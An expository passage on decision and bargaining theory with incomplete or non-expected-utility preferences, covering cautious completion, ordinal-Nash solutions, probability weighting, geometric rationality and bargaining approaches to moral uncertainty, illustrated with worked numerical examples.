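An adviser can defend part of a client's ranking to anyone, but may still have to recommend something when that part doesn't rank the available options. Gilboa and colleagues deal with this by giving a decision maker two rankings. An option ranks at least as high as another in the "objective" ranking if she could convince any reasonable person that it is at least as good. It ranks at least as high in the "subjective" ranking if nobody could convince her that she was wrong to choose it. They draw an analogy with the law. A criminal court convicts only if the prosecution proves guilt and otherwise acquits, much as Bewley's negotiator falls back on the status quo. A civil court has no such default and has to decide for one side or the other.

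Their model, like Bewley's, has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. The objective ranking has gaps: one option ranks at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. The subjective ranking is complete, and two conditions connect it to the objective one:

- Consistency: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is subjectively at least as good too.
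- Caution: if f has no uncertainty about probabilities, and g is not objectively at least as good as f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that these conditions, together with some standard axioms, imply that the subjective ranking is maximin over the same set of distributions.

They deliberately give up full independence for the subjective ranking. Suppose one bet pays 1 if A happens, another pays 1 if B happens, exactly one of the two will happen, and nobody knows how likely either is. The decision maker treats the bets as equally good because she has no reason to favour either. Independence would then make a half-and-half mixture of the two bets exactly as good as either bet alone. But only the mixture gives her a known 50% chance of winning. She can fairly object that her indifference was only a default and shouldn't be used to draw further conclusions.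 They keep independence for objective preferences, because those rest on reasons.

The authors admit that Caution is an extreme way to fill the gaps. With no information about probabilities, a cautious person turns down a gamble that gains 1 in every possible situation except one, in which it loses a tiny amount. They regard Consistency as fundamental, but Caution as only one option. Another is to pick a single distribution from the set and maximise expected utility with it, which satisfies Consistency and restores independence. For Ana this would mean naming weights for u1 and u2 after all.

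The model does not directly cover someone with gaps in her tastes, because its axioms rule them out. Gilboa and colleagues note that one can always redescribe uncertainty about tastes as uncertainty about which option will bring more well-being. They find this natural for someone renting a car who does not know how much she will drive, but less so for a diner who knows the restaurant well and can't decide between steak and lobster.

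Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2013), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, offer a version for tastes. Their decision maker has a set of utility functions and is unsure how risk-averse to be. She finds a lottery's certainty equivalent under each function, which is the sure amount exactly as good as the lottery, and values the lottery at the smallest of these amounts. Suppose her set contains two functions, one proportional to money and the other to its square root. An even chance of €100 or nothing is worth €50 under the first and €25 under the second, so she values it at €25 and would rather have a sure €30. They also derive this rule by cautiously completing an incomplete ranking.

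Certainty equivalents do not change when someone rescales a utility function, so the method avoids the scale problem for gambles over money. Applying it to Ana's packages requires a yardstick, and the choice still matters somewhat. If utility is proportional to cash, the smallest cash equivalents are €10,000 for X, €5,000 for Y and €25,000 for Z. The other yardstick from the earlier example is paid leave, with two months worth 0.1 under u1 and 0.2 under u2. The smallest equivalents are then one month for X, two for Y and five for Z. Ana takes Z either way, but X ranks above Y in cash and below it in paid leave.

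### Keeping offers open

A bargainer does not always have to choose at once. Bonatti, Faella and Sauro (2014), in *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining*, describe Bob, who wants piano lessons and gets offers from two teachers. Carl charges $15 per person for a class of five or $35 for private lessons, and Mary charges $20 per person for a class of three or $40 for private lessons. Bob prefers Carl's private lessons to Carl's class, which he finds too big, and Mary's class to her private lessons, which he finds too expensive. He has not yet formed a preference between Carl's private lessons and Mary's class. Someone indifferent might toss a coin, but Bob wants to attend the trial lesson each teacher offers before he chooses.

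Their other example is a software agent that shops for a phone on behalf of a buyer, Alice. She can rank operating systems, colours and brands separately, but no attribute takes priority. She prefers her third-choice brand with her favourite system to her second-choice brand with her second-choice system, but she also prefers her favourite brand with her second-choice system to her second-choice brand with her favourite system. Giving the agent a complete ranking would take her about as long as comparing all the phones herself. They propose that the agent work with a partial ranking, remove the offers that are worse than some other offer, and return a shortlist. Alice then makes the final choice, and she can use preferences she never thought to tell the agent about.

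To support this, they set out what they call partial decision theory. They drop completeness, keep several standard axioms about mixtures, and add a new one, Axiom 6. Suppose a person prefers a lottery over g1 and g2 to a lottery over f1 and f2 with the same probabilities. Axiom 6 then requires her to prefer at least one of g1 and g2 to at least one of f1 and f2. The idea is that incomparability between options should carry over to mixtures of those options. They prove that if each prize of one lottery is either incomparable or equivalent to each prize of another, the person cannot prefer either lottery to the other.

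Axiom 6 conflicts with expected multi-utility. Let f1 and f2 both be package Z, let g1 be X and g2 be Y, and let the probability be one half. Under expected multi-utility, Ana prefers the coin flip between X and Y to Z, because the coin flip scores 0.55 and Z scores 0.5 under both of her utility functions. Axiom 6 would require her to prefer X to Z or Y to Z, but she prefers neither to Z. Changing the numbers slightly doesn't remove the conflict. If Z scored 0.6 under both functions, she would prefer it to the coin flip without preferring it to X or to Y, which also violates the axiom.

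Bonatti and colleagues motivate Axiom 6 by asking why someone who cannot compare f and g should prefer one mixture of the two to another. Expected multi-utility already rules out such a preference, because two functions that rank f and g in opposite orders also rank any two different mixtures of them in opposite orders. Axiom 6 requires more, which is hard to defend if one of Ana's columns is her true utility function, since the coin flip then has a higher expected utility than Z whichever column it is. The axiom is more attractive if she has no true function, because once the coin has landed she will hold X or Y, and she prefers neither of them to Z. The dispute makes little practical difference for a shopping agent that only draws up shortlists of phones, because nobody is offering Alice a lottery over phones.

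### Bargaining when the parties have gaps

In a negotiation, each side's best move may depend on the other's. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium (which is different from the Nash solution), a combination of strategies from which no player would prefer to deviate alone. Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, shows that the equilibria of a game whose players have gaps in their preferences are exactly the equilibria of certain games in which those gaps have been filled. If each player's preferences can be represented by several suitably concave functions, one can fill the gaps by taking weighted averages of those functions.

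Bade's examples are markets with a few large firms that want both high profits and high sales. In a simple case, two firms sell the same good at a price of 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 0.3 to make. Each firm cares about profit and revenue but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If both give all the weight to profit, each produces about 0.23 in equilibrium. If both give all the weight to revenue, each produces about 0.33. If one cares only about revenue and the other only about profit, they produce about 0.43 and 0.13. All of these outcomes are equilibria of the original game, as are those that result from weights in between.

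Ana's case shows why concavity matters. Suppose the employer will grant whichever of the three packages she asks for. Asking for Z is an equilibrium, because she prefers neither of the other packages to Z. Some complete ranking consistent with her preferences puts Z first, but no weighted average of u1 and u2 does, so an analyst who tried only weighted averages would miss this equilibrium. The discrepancy disappears if she can also ask for lotteries, because she prefers the coin flip to Z, so asking for Z is no longer an equilibrium.

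Gaps in preferences therefore make predictions less precise. According to a review of *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, Bade observes that such games have many equilibria, because players with gaps rarely find a deviation they prefer. The usual methods of narrowing down equilibria seem to help less than one might hope.

Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015), in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*, doubt that equilibrium is the right idea here, because a player who has no preference between her equilibrium strategy and some alternative has no clear incentive to stick to her equilibrium strategy. They assume only that each player avoids a strategy if a different one would give her a better outcome whatever the other players might do, and that all the players know this about one another. They prove that learning more about the players' preferences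 can remove strategies from the set that remains but can never add any. An adviser who knows only roughly what both sides prefer can therefore start discarding strategies, since later information about their preferences won't bring them back.

One can extend Bade's approach to the Nash solution by computing that solution for every possible weighting of Ana's functions. Suppose the employer again gains 0.5 from X or Y and 0.6 from Z, and only the three sure packages are available. The Nash solution is X if u1 has a weight above 5/9, Y if it has a weight below 4/9, and Z in between. All three packages are therefore possible, including Z, which was not E-admissible when Ana chose alone. Z is possible here because the employer prefers it, so it only has to be fairly good for Ana.

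In *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025), the parties have known utilities, but the criterion for ranking deals is incomplete. Suppose a mediator cannot rank an equal deal against an unequal one with a higher total, and recommends both. Then a new deal appears that is better for everyone than the equal deal, but still has a lower total than the unequal one. It seems natural to replace the equal deal with the new one and keep recommending the unequal deal. The set-valued version of Nash's contraction independence forbids this, because if the unequal deal is still recommended, every deal previously recommended with it must be too.

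Nakada and Nakamura replace that axiom with two weaker ones that allow the mediator's response. Together with efficiency, scale invariance and continuity, the weaker axioms lead to what they call coarse Nash solutions. Each solution has an "improving set" A of changes that count as improvements. If x and y list the parties' utility gains over disagreement from two deals, then y beats x when

log y − log x lies in A.

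The logarithms mean that only proportional changes in each party's gain matter. The set A must be open. It must contain every change that benefits all parties and no change that benefits nobody, and two improvements in succession must together count as an improvement. The solution is the set of all deals that no available deal beats.

If A contains every change that raises the product of the gains, the result is the ordinary Nash solution. If A contains only changes that benefit everyone, the mediator can rule out a deal only when another is better for all parties. Other coarse Nash solutions lie between these extremes. A mediator might be unsure how much bargaining power each side has, and reject a deal only if another has a higher weighted product under every plausible division of power. Or she might ignore small differences, and reject a deal only if another has a product larger by some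 minimum percentage or is better for everyone.

Suppose Ana averages her functions with equal weights, which makes the products 0.275 for X and Y and 0.3 for Z. Z then beats X and Y as long as her share of the bargaining power is below about 66%. A mediator who puts her share between 40% and 60% will recommend only Z, but one who thinks it could be as high as 70% will keep all three packages. A mediator who ignores differences of less than 10% will also keep all three, because the product for Z is only 9% higher. Nakada and Nakamura prove that every coarse Nash solution contains the deals that the Nash product would select under some fixed division of bargaining power. If the criterion treats the parties alike, the coarse solution includes the ordinary Nash solution, so a mediator who adopts such a criterion may keep additional deals but will never exclude the ordinary solution.

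## Bargaining with complete preferences that break the independence axiom

People who make the Allais choices can rank every lottery, but their rankings violate independence. They settle for $2,400 instead of a chance of $2,500 when this raises their chance of winning something from 99% to certainty, but not when it raises it from 33% to 34%.

Independence requires them to ignore the 66 tickets that both options share. They can reply that those tickets do matter, because they decide whether a bad draw would be a rare disaster or the likeliest result. That is a considered view about risk, and more questions would not remove it. (Whether someone could exploit them for holding it is a separate matter.)

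### Weighting probabilities

Rank-dependent utility is a rule that allows the Allais choices. Grant and Kajii (1995), in *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory*, count it among the most widely applied alternatives to expected utility. It combines a utility function u for outcomes with a weighting function w for probabilities, which rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. For a lottery with three outcomes, ordered from best to worst, the value is

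w(p1) × u(x1) + [w(p1 + p2) − w(p1)] × u(x2) + [1 − w(p1 + p2)] × u(x3).

Likewise, in a lottery with more outcomes, the weight on each outcome is w(the probability of doing at least that well) minus w(the probability of doing strictly better). If w(p) = p, the rule is expected utility.

Suppose someone values money linearly and has w(p) = p^1.25. In the first Allais choice, she gives the 1% chance of nothing a weight of about 1.25%, so the gamble is worth $2,395 to her, less than the sure $2,400. In the second choice, the 33% chance of $2,500 is worth $625 and the 34% chance of $2,400 is worth $623. She therefore makes both of the common choices, even though her utility for money is linear.

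Such a person can be risk averse for two reasons. In *The Effect of Decision Weights in Bargaining Problems*, Peters and Köbberling (2003) distinguish utility risk aversion, which comes from the curvature of u, from probabilistic risk aversion, which comes from w. Expected utility allows only utility risk aversion.

### Objections backed by a risk of breakdown

The ordinal-Nash solution of Rubinstein and colleagues is defined without using utility. Here px denotes the lottery that gives deal x with probability p and breakdown otherwise. A deal y is an ordinal-Nash solution if, for every deal x and every probability p, whenever one party prefers px to y, the other finds py at least as good as x.

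In *The Nash Solution*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) explain this as an argument between the parties. Party 1 objects to a deal y by demanding x and threatening steps, such as a walkout, that would leave only a probability p of any agreement. The threat is credible if party 1 prefers x with probability p to y for certain. Party 2 can counter by insisting on y despite the risk, which is credible if party 2 prefers y with probability p to conceding x. The solution is a deal for which every credible objection has a credible counter.

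Suppose two people are dividing a dollar, and both value money linearly and take probabilities at face value. They are about to agree on 60 cents for party 1 and 40 cents for party 2 when party 2 demands an even split and threatens an 18% risk of breakdown. The threat is credible because an 82% chance of 50 cents is worth 41 cents to party 2, more than the 40 cents on offer. Insisting on 60 cents at the same risk is worth 49.2 cents to party 1, less than the 50 cents from conceding, so the 60–40 division fails. An even split survives if party 1 demands 60 cents, because party 1 would run a risk of at most 16.7% to get 60 cents instead of 50, while party 2 would run a risk of up to 20% to keep 50 cents instead of 40.

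When both parties maximise expected utility, this definition leads to the Nash product. Let their utility functions be u and v, with breakdown worth 0 to both, and compare y with a deal x that party 1 likes better:

1. Party 1 can credibly demand x if p × u(x) > u(y), so p must be above u(y)/u(x).
2. Party 2 can credibly insist on y if p × v(y) ≥ v(x), so p must be at least v(x)/v(y).
3. Party 2 can answer every credible demand only if the first threshold is at least as high as the second: u(y)/u(x) ≥ v(x)/v(y).
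4. Multiplying out gives u(y) × v(y) ≥ u(x) × v(x).

Swapping the parties gives the same inequality for deals that party 2 prefers to y. No deal can be better than y for both, since party 1 could demand it without risk and party 2 would not resist. A deal that is better for neither has no larger product. So if y is an ordinal-Nash solution, it maximises the product. The steps are reversible, so the converse also holds.

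The derivation gives the product a meaning that Nash's axioms did not. The largest risk of breakdown that party 1 would run to get x instead of y is 1 − u(y)/u(x). For party 2, defending y, it is 1 − v(x)/v(y). When the parties disagree about which of two deals is better, the deal with the larger product is the one whose supporter would run the larger risk. Osborne and Rubinstein regard the multiplication as a technical device and prefer the definition by objections. They note that in 1930 Frederik Zeuthen had already modelled negotiators who weigh the risk of breakdown.

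Nash's contraction independence also changes form, because the set of deals now stays fixed and the preferences vary. Suppose the solution is y, and party 1 becomes more afraid of risking breakdown for deals better than y, while its attitude toward deals worse than y stays the same. The revised axiom requires the solution to remain y. Party 1 now has fewer credible objections and can answer party 2's objections as well as before. Osborne and Rubinstein still call this axiom the most problematic.

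They also describe a procedure, due to J. V. Howard, that produces the Nash solution without anyone reporting a utility function. Party 1 names a deal y, then party 2 names a deal x and a probability p. The talks end without a deal with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, party 1 chooses between x and the lottery py. In the dollar example, if party 1 names 60 cents for itself, party 2 does best to propose an even split with p = 5/6, the highest probability at which party 1 will still accept the split. Each then expects about 42 cents. Party 1 does better by naming 50 cents at the start, since party 2 then has no reason to introduce risk.

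### When one party weights probabilities

Now let party 2 weight a probability p of success as p². Both parties still value money linearly, and party 1 still uses probabilities unchanged. The calculation for this case is original, but it can be checked against published formulas.

Let y and x be party 1's shares under two possible deals, with x larger. Party 1 will risk breakdown for x if p > y/x. Party 2 will insist on y if p² × (1 − y) ≥ 1 − x, which means that p is at least √((1 − x)/(1 − y)). As before, the first threshold must be at least as high as the second, and rearranging gives

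y × √(1 − y) ≥ x × √(1 − x).

The same inequality comes from party 2's objections, so the solution maximizes x√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so party 1 gets 2/3 of the dollar. An even split fails because party 1 could demand 2/3 at a 20% risk of breakdown, which is worth 53 cents to it. At the same risk, party 2 would value insisting on 50 cents at 0.64 × 50 = 32 cents, so it would rather concede and keep 33 cents.

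Houba, Tieman and Brinksma (1996), in *The Nash- and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution for Decision Weight Utility Functions*, derive a general formula for dividing a dollar. If an ordinal-Nash solution exists, it maximises

u1(x)^w2′(1) × u2(1 − x)^w1′(1),

where w1′(1) and w2′(1) are the slopes of the two weighting functions at certainty. Here the slopes are 1 and 2, so the formula gives x² × (1 − x). This is the square of x√(1 − x), and it is largest at the same point, 2/3.

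Each party's exponent is the *other* party's slope, so a steeper slope weakens a party's own position. With a slope of 2, a 1% risk of breakdown lowers a deal's value by about 2%. Only the slope at certainty matters because, as Houba and colleagues explain, a demand for slightly more money is worth only a slight risk. If both parties squared probabilities, their slopes would be equal and they would split the dollar evenly.

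Different weighting functions can therefore lead to the same division. In the economist Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, the weight on a chance p of success is p/(1 + (1 − p)β), which has slope 1 + β at certainty. If party 2 has β = 1, it values an even chance of a prize at a third of the prize. With squaring, it would value that chance at a quarter of the prize, but party 1 gets 2/3 in both cases. Houba and colleagues note that the weighting functions consistent with experiments have slopes of at least 1 at certainty. A person with such a function would typically be at a disadvantage against an expected-utility maximiser with the same utility for money.

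With squared weights, p² × (1 − x) ranks lotteries between one deal and breakdown exactly as p × √(1 − x) does, so anyone who saw party 2 choose only among these lotteries would take her for an expected-utility maximiser with curved utility. Other choices would show that she is not one. For example, if the top Allais prize were $2,700 instead of $2,500, she would take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the 33% chance of $2,700 in the second.

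In a negotiation where the only risk is breakdown, the violation of independence may therefore not show in the parties' behaviour. Volij's *A Remark on Bargaining and Non-Expected Utility* reaches a related conclusion about a game in which the parties take turns making offers and each rejection may end the talks. If their preferences are dynamically consistent, meaning they still want to carry out their earlier plans as the game unfolds, their behaviour is indistinguishable from that of expected-utility maximisers.

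### Cases with no solution

The definition of the ordinal-Nash solution applies to any complete ranking of lotteries, but for some rankings no deal survives every objection. Suppose party 2 dislikes losing certainty but is otherwise close to risk-neutral, with w(p) = 0.95p + 0.05p^21. The slope at certainty is again 2, so the only candidate is a 2/3 share for party 1. Party 2 can object by demanding an even split at a 28% risk of breakdown, because it values a 72% chance of 50 cents at about 34 cents, slightly more than the 33 it already has. Party 1 would expect only 48 cents from insisting on 2/3 at that risk, so it prefers to concede and take 50. But the even split also fails, because party 1 can credibly ask for slightly more at a slight risk, and can repeat this until it is back at 2/3.

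The cycle arises because party 2 avoids small risks but is willing to take large ones. Once a deal is uncertain, further risk reduces its value to her by little more than it would for a risk-neutral person. An expected-utility maximiser cannot produce such a cycle, because the Nash product then ranks all the deals in a single order.

How serious this problem is depends on which preferences the theory has to cover. Rubinstein and colleagues extended the Nash solution under assumptions that Grant and Kajii consider too restrictive. Grant and Kajii argue that these assumptions exclude essentially every rank-dependent preference that can explain the choice paradoxes, which were the reason for developing alternatives to expected utility. They show that a modified analysis works for a wider class, which they call preferences with a "disagreement linear representation" and which includes some rank-dependent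 preferences. The term describes party 2 with her squared weights, because taking a square root makes her ranking of lotteries against breakdown linear in p.

Hanany and Safra (2000), in *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution to exist and be unique, using a construction they call induced utilities. Burgos, Grant and Kajii, in *Bargaining and boldness*, weaken the solution instead. They study a game in which several bargainers take turns making offers and talks may break down. If preferences are smooth, the outcome approaches one where the bargainers are "equally marginally bold" as the risk of breakdown shrinks, meaning they are equally willing to risk disagreement for a marginal gain.

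Every ordinal-Nash solution meets that condition when preferences are smooth, but an equally bold outcome can exist even when there is no ordinal-Nash solution. Burgos and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equally bold outcome whenever all the bargainers are risk-averse and follow rank-dependent utility. It maximises a Nash product with unequal exponents, which depend on how much each party values certainty at the margin. In the example with the cycle, this outcome is again the 2/3 division. However, the defence of the deal is weaker, because it is safe against small demands but not against party 2's demand for half.

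### Does caution cost a bargainer money?

Under expected utility, a more risk-averse party gets a worse deal from the Nash solution, and the squared weights seemed to show that caution about probabilities has the same effect. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) reaches a different result from almost the same assumptions. It uses Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk, which is rank-dependent utility with linear utility for money. Both parties in the dollar example fit this theory.

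Volij and Winter first apply Nash's product to the values that the dual theory assigns to lotteries over divisions. They argue that Nash's axioms are as well justified here as under expected utility, because these values are unique up to the choice of zero and unit. If both parties are risk-averse, then for every lottery, some sure division is at least as good for both. A sure division that gives party 1 a share x is worth x to party 1 and 1 − x to party 2. The product is therefore x(1 − x), which is largest when each party gets half, regardless of party 2's squared weights.

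They find this more sensible than the usual result. A sure division involves no risk, so it is puzzling that the parties' attitudes to risk should affect it. Under the dual theory, those attitudes matter only when the agreed outcome is itself a lottery. Two risk-loving parties, for instance, will gamble for the whole dollar. Suppose party 1 is risk-neutral and party 2 weights a probability p as √p. If q is party 1's chance of winning, the product to be maximized is q√(1 − q), so party 1 wins with probability 2/3. Party 2 does worse because it is fonder of risk, whereas in the usual result being fonder of risk helps.

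The two methods give different divisions for the cautious party 2 because they scale deals down differently. An ordinal-Nash objection compares y with a *probability* of x. Volij and Winter show that the product of dual-theory values corresponds to objections that compare y with a *fraction* of x. If one party prefers a share α of what it would get under x to all of what it gets under y, the other must find the same share of y at least as good as all of x. This comparison adds no risk, so party 2's weights don't affect it.

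The right comparison for a negotiation depends on what the parties lose by holding out. Suppose the parties alternate offers, starting with party 1. If each rejection brings a 1% risk of breakdown, party 1 gets about 67 cents. If each rejection instead delays payment, so that both parties value the money 1% less, party 1 gets about 50.3 cents. As the risk and the loss in value shrink, the first game approaches the ordinal-Nash division and the second approaches an even split. Under expected utility, the two games would have the same result. A union is closer to the first game if its employer might close the plant during a strike, and closer to the second if it is only losing a week's wages.

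Volij and Winter consider the experimental evidence limited and weak. The experiments they cite, by Murnighan and colleagues in 1988, mildly supported the idea that risk aversion is a disadvantage. But those negotiations had a strict deadline, so a bargainer who rejected a late offer risked ending with nothing. Both theories predict that risk aversion is a disadvantage in this kind of game.

Safra and Zilcha (1993) also do not find a single rule. In *Bargaining solutions without the expected utility hypothesis*, they extend Nash's product to preferences that still have a utility function unique up to the choice of zero and unit, even though it is not an expected utility. For preferences that have such functions only locally, they propose that the parties find the Nash solution among deals close to the status quo, treat it as the new starting point, and repeat until no further improvement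 is possible. According to Volij and Winter, Safra and Zilcha also give an example in which a party loses when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

Peters and Köbberling study the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the efficient deal that gives both parties the same fraction of the utility of their best deal. In a large class of problems, a party gains if its opponent's utility function becomes more risk-averse, but loses if the opponent becomes more cautious about probabilities. They report no such regular pattern for the Nash solution. Houba and colleagues use a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution based on gambles against breakdown, which gives a different result in the dollar example. Their solution is the division that each party finds as good as the same chance p of the whole dollar. That requires p = x for party 1 and p² = 1 − x for party 2, so party 1 gets about 62 cents and again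 benefits from party 2's caution.

### The rankings the method still needs

The ordinal-Nash solution dispenses with utility functions, but it is still not easy to use because each party must rank sure deals against gambles on other deals. Bastianello and LiCalzi call this requirement "covert" and avoid it by working with the probability that a party will accept a deal.

The requirement can even be greater than under expected utility. Suppose someone says that her second-best deal is as good as a 2/3 chance of her best, and her third-best is as good as a 2/3 chance of her second-best. If she maximises expected utility, an adviser can multiply the two probabilities and conclude that the third-best is as good as a 4/9 chance of the best. With Gul's weighting and β = 1, the correct figure is 2/5. An adviser who doesn't know her weighting function has to ask her separately what chance of the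 best is as good as the third-best.

Suppose Ana no longer fits either column of her table but can rank every gamble. Her employer gains 0.5 from package X and 0.6 from Z, and it maximises expected utility, so it would accept a risk of breakdown of up to about 17% to get Z instead of X. Ana prefers X. If she would accept a risk of up to 20% to get it, X defeats Z, and if she would accept only 10%, Z defeats X. Her adviser can compare the two packages from these risk limits alone. But if Ana would certainly accept a 10% risk, would certainly refuse a 30% risk, and has no preference in between, the employer's 17% lies in the range where she has no preference, and the method does not determine which package wins.

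## Treating one's own conflicting preferences as parties to a bargain

Both columns of Ana's table may describe her at once, in which case she is divided rather than mistaken, like the doctor choosing a post abroad. Averaging the columns never makes the compromise package Z the best choice. If she prefers one package to another only when both columns agree, none of the three is ruled out. Another approach is to imagine that the columns belong to two people negotiating over what Ana should do. Each has a vNM utility function, so Nash's theory applies to them even if it does not apply to Ana.

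### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, proposed a general version of this idea in 2022. He calls an agent geometrically rational if it ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of their expected utilities under several possible utility functions. If the functions u1, …, un take values between 0 and 1, and their weights p1, …, pn add up to 1, the value of a lottery L is

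E_L[u1]^p1 × E_L[u2]^p2 × … × E_L[un]^pn,

where E_L[u1] is the expected utility of L under u1. With a single function this is ordinary expected utility. With two equally weighted functions that are both 0 at disagreement, it ranks lotteries exactly as the Nash product does.

At equal weights, Ana can therefore multiply her two expected utilities. X and Y each score 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and Z scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Z is the best sure package. It stays the best as long as u1's weight is between about 30% and 70%. If Ana can also choose lotteries, the coin flip between X and Y beats Z, with a score of 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. She also prefers the flip to either of its prizes, which is impossible for someone with a vNM utility function.

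The formula averages over the lottery's outcomes before taking the geometric mean over the functions, and this order matters. If Ana took the geometric mean first, she would have an ordinary vNM utility function, √(u1 × u2). X, Y and the coin flip would each be worth about 0.32, and Z would be worth 0.5. Someone who wants compromises but dislikes coin flips could adopt this function and still satisfy all four vNM axioms. She would choose Z over the flip, even though the flip is better according to both u1 and u2.

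Multiplying also removes the scale problem. If Ana triples u2, every product triples and the ranking stays the same. But multiplying, unlike averaging, needs a meaningful zero in each column, because moving the zero can change the ranking. If she adds 1 to every entry in u2, X scores 1.1, Z scores 0.75 and Y scores 0.2, so X wins.

### Alice and Bob choose a city

Garrabrant defends the coin flip and the broken axiom with a case about a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to settle for life. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and his preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which he would like best of all and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these illustrative ones fit the story:

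| City | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Boston | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| California | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The couple puts the chance of the offer at 80%. They will go to California if it comes, and they want to agree now on where to go if it doesn't. With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob's expected utility is 0.84 and Alice's is 0.28, for a product of 0.2352. With Boston, the figures are 0.96 and 0.2, for a product of 0.192. They therefore plan on Atlanta, although they prefer Boston to Atlanta when California is not possible. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their ranking, which violates independence.

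The reversal happens because the product depends on proportional gains. Bob already expects a lot from California, so making Boston the fallback raises his expected utility by only 14%, while making Atlanta the fallback raises Alice's by 40%. With these numbers, Atlanta is the better fallback whenever the chance of California is above one in eight.

If the offer falls through, Garrabrant thinks the couple should still go to Atlanta, because Bob has already had his share, a good chance at California. The couple's idea of fairness takes into account what would have happened if he had got the job. Critics reply that a trader could exploit the couple by charging them to switch back to Boston.

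One can also try to rescue independence by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Atlanta after a lost chance at California" and "Atlanta when there was never such a chance" could be different outcomes with different utilities. But the value of living in Atlanta would then depend on how likely California had once been, and if outcomes are described in that much detail, independence places almost no constraint on anyone's choices.

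A more practical objection is that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, and both might be better off. Garrabrant accepts that a couple who could transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum of their utilities and then compensate each other. He chose a decision about where to live because no payment would easily make up for it. Compensation is often difficult within one person too. If Ana takes the long hours, she gets extra pay but still loses her evenings.

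One can also deny that a couple has preferences at all, and say that it only has a procedure for making decisions. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports the view that only a weighted sum of individual utilities should count as a group's preferences. Garrabrant asks why Bob should then count as having preferences, since he too has several kinds of preference that conflict. The analogy between a couple and a person is weaker in one respect, because Alice can be wronged if Bob always gets his way, whereas it is less clear that Ana wrongs anyone by always following u1.

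### Two programs that might merge

There are reasons besides fairness to abandon expected utility. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considered two AI systems that want to cooperate. They could avoid the costs of bargaining and enforcing contracts by building a third system that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it all their assets. Two months later, Dai described a case in which they would not agree to this.

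One system gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same utilities for staples. At most one can succeed, and both can fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each. Suppose a merged system would have a 95% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, or a 94% chance of reaching the staple target. If it maximised an equally weighted average of the two utilities, it would always make paperclips. The staple system would foresee this and refuse to merge.

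A merged system that chose its goal with a fair coin would give the original systems chances of 47.5% and 47%, which both might prefer to war. But no expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers a lottery to each of its prizes, so none would insist on the coin flip. Two expected-utility maximisers may therefore agree to merge only into a system that isn't an expected-utility maximiser.

The systems could get around this by tossing a coin that both trust and then building a successor with the winner's utility function. The successor would be an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, but the joint decision to toss the coin would maximise a fixed weighted average of the two functions only if the options tied. The terms of a merger also depend on what would happen without one. A system with an 80% chance of winning a war that did little damage would not accept an even coin flip.

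### Moral theories as bargainers

Philosophers have developed the internal bargain furthest for moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is correct. The most popular proposal resembles expected expected utility, but it replaces utility functions with moral theories and weights them by the person's credences, or degrees of belief. The scale problem is severe here, because it is unclear how to compare a unit of wrongness under a theory of absolute duties with a unit under utilitarianism.

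Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as the parties to a bargain and use credences as exponents. For two theories with credences p1 and p2, the person chooses the option a that maximises

(u1(a) − u1(d))^p1 × (u2(a) − u2(d))^p2,

where d is the disagreement point. Maximising this product is equivalent to maximising the average logarithm of the gains, so the rule is averse to risk about which theory is true. It favours options that do reasonably well under every theory.

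In one example, James has a fixed budget for charity and is unsure whether fighting poverty or helping animals does more good. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, then under averaging he should give everything to one cause unless the two tie. Suppose he has 70% credence in the theory that favours fighting poverty, and disagreement is as bad by each theory's standards as the worst available option. The Nash product, weighted by credence, is then largest when he gives 70% to poverty and 30% to animals, which is close to what many donors want to do.

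The product is just as large if James gives the whole budget to one cause, chosen by a lottery with a 70% chance of picking poverty. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy with the lottery, and they count this against the bargaining approach.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop a less mathematical model that Bostrom (2009) had sketched as a metaphor. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises before they vote, and a lottery then picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a small group something to bargain with, whereas under majority rule a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore everyone else. Because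 a lottery could pick an option that hardly anyone supports, Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should negotiate as if there will be one, but that the option with the most votes should then win. Real politicians would realize that there is no lottery, but one can stipulate that the imaginary delegates believe there will be.

Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in an absolute ban on pork. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She would choose the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the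 curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

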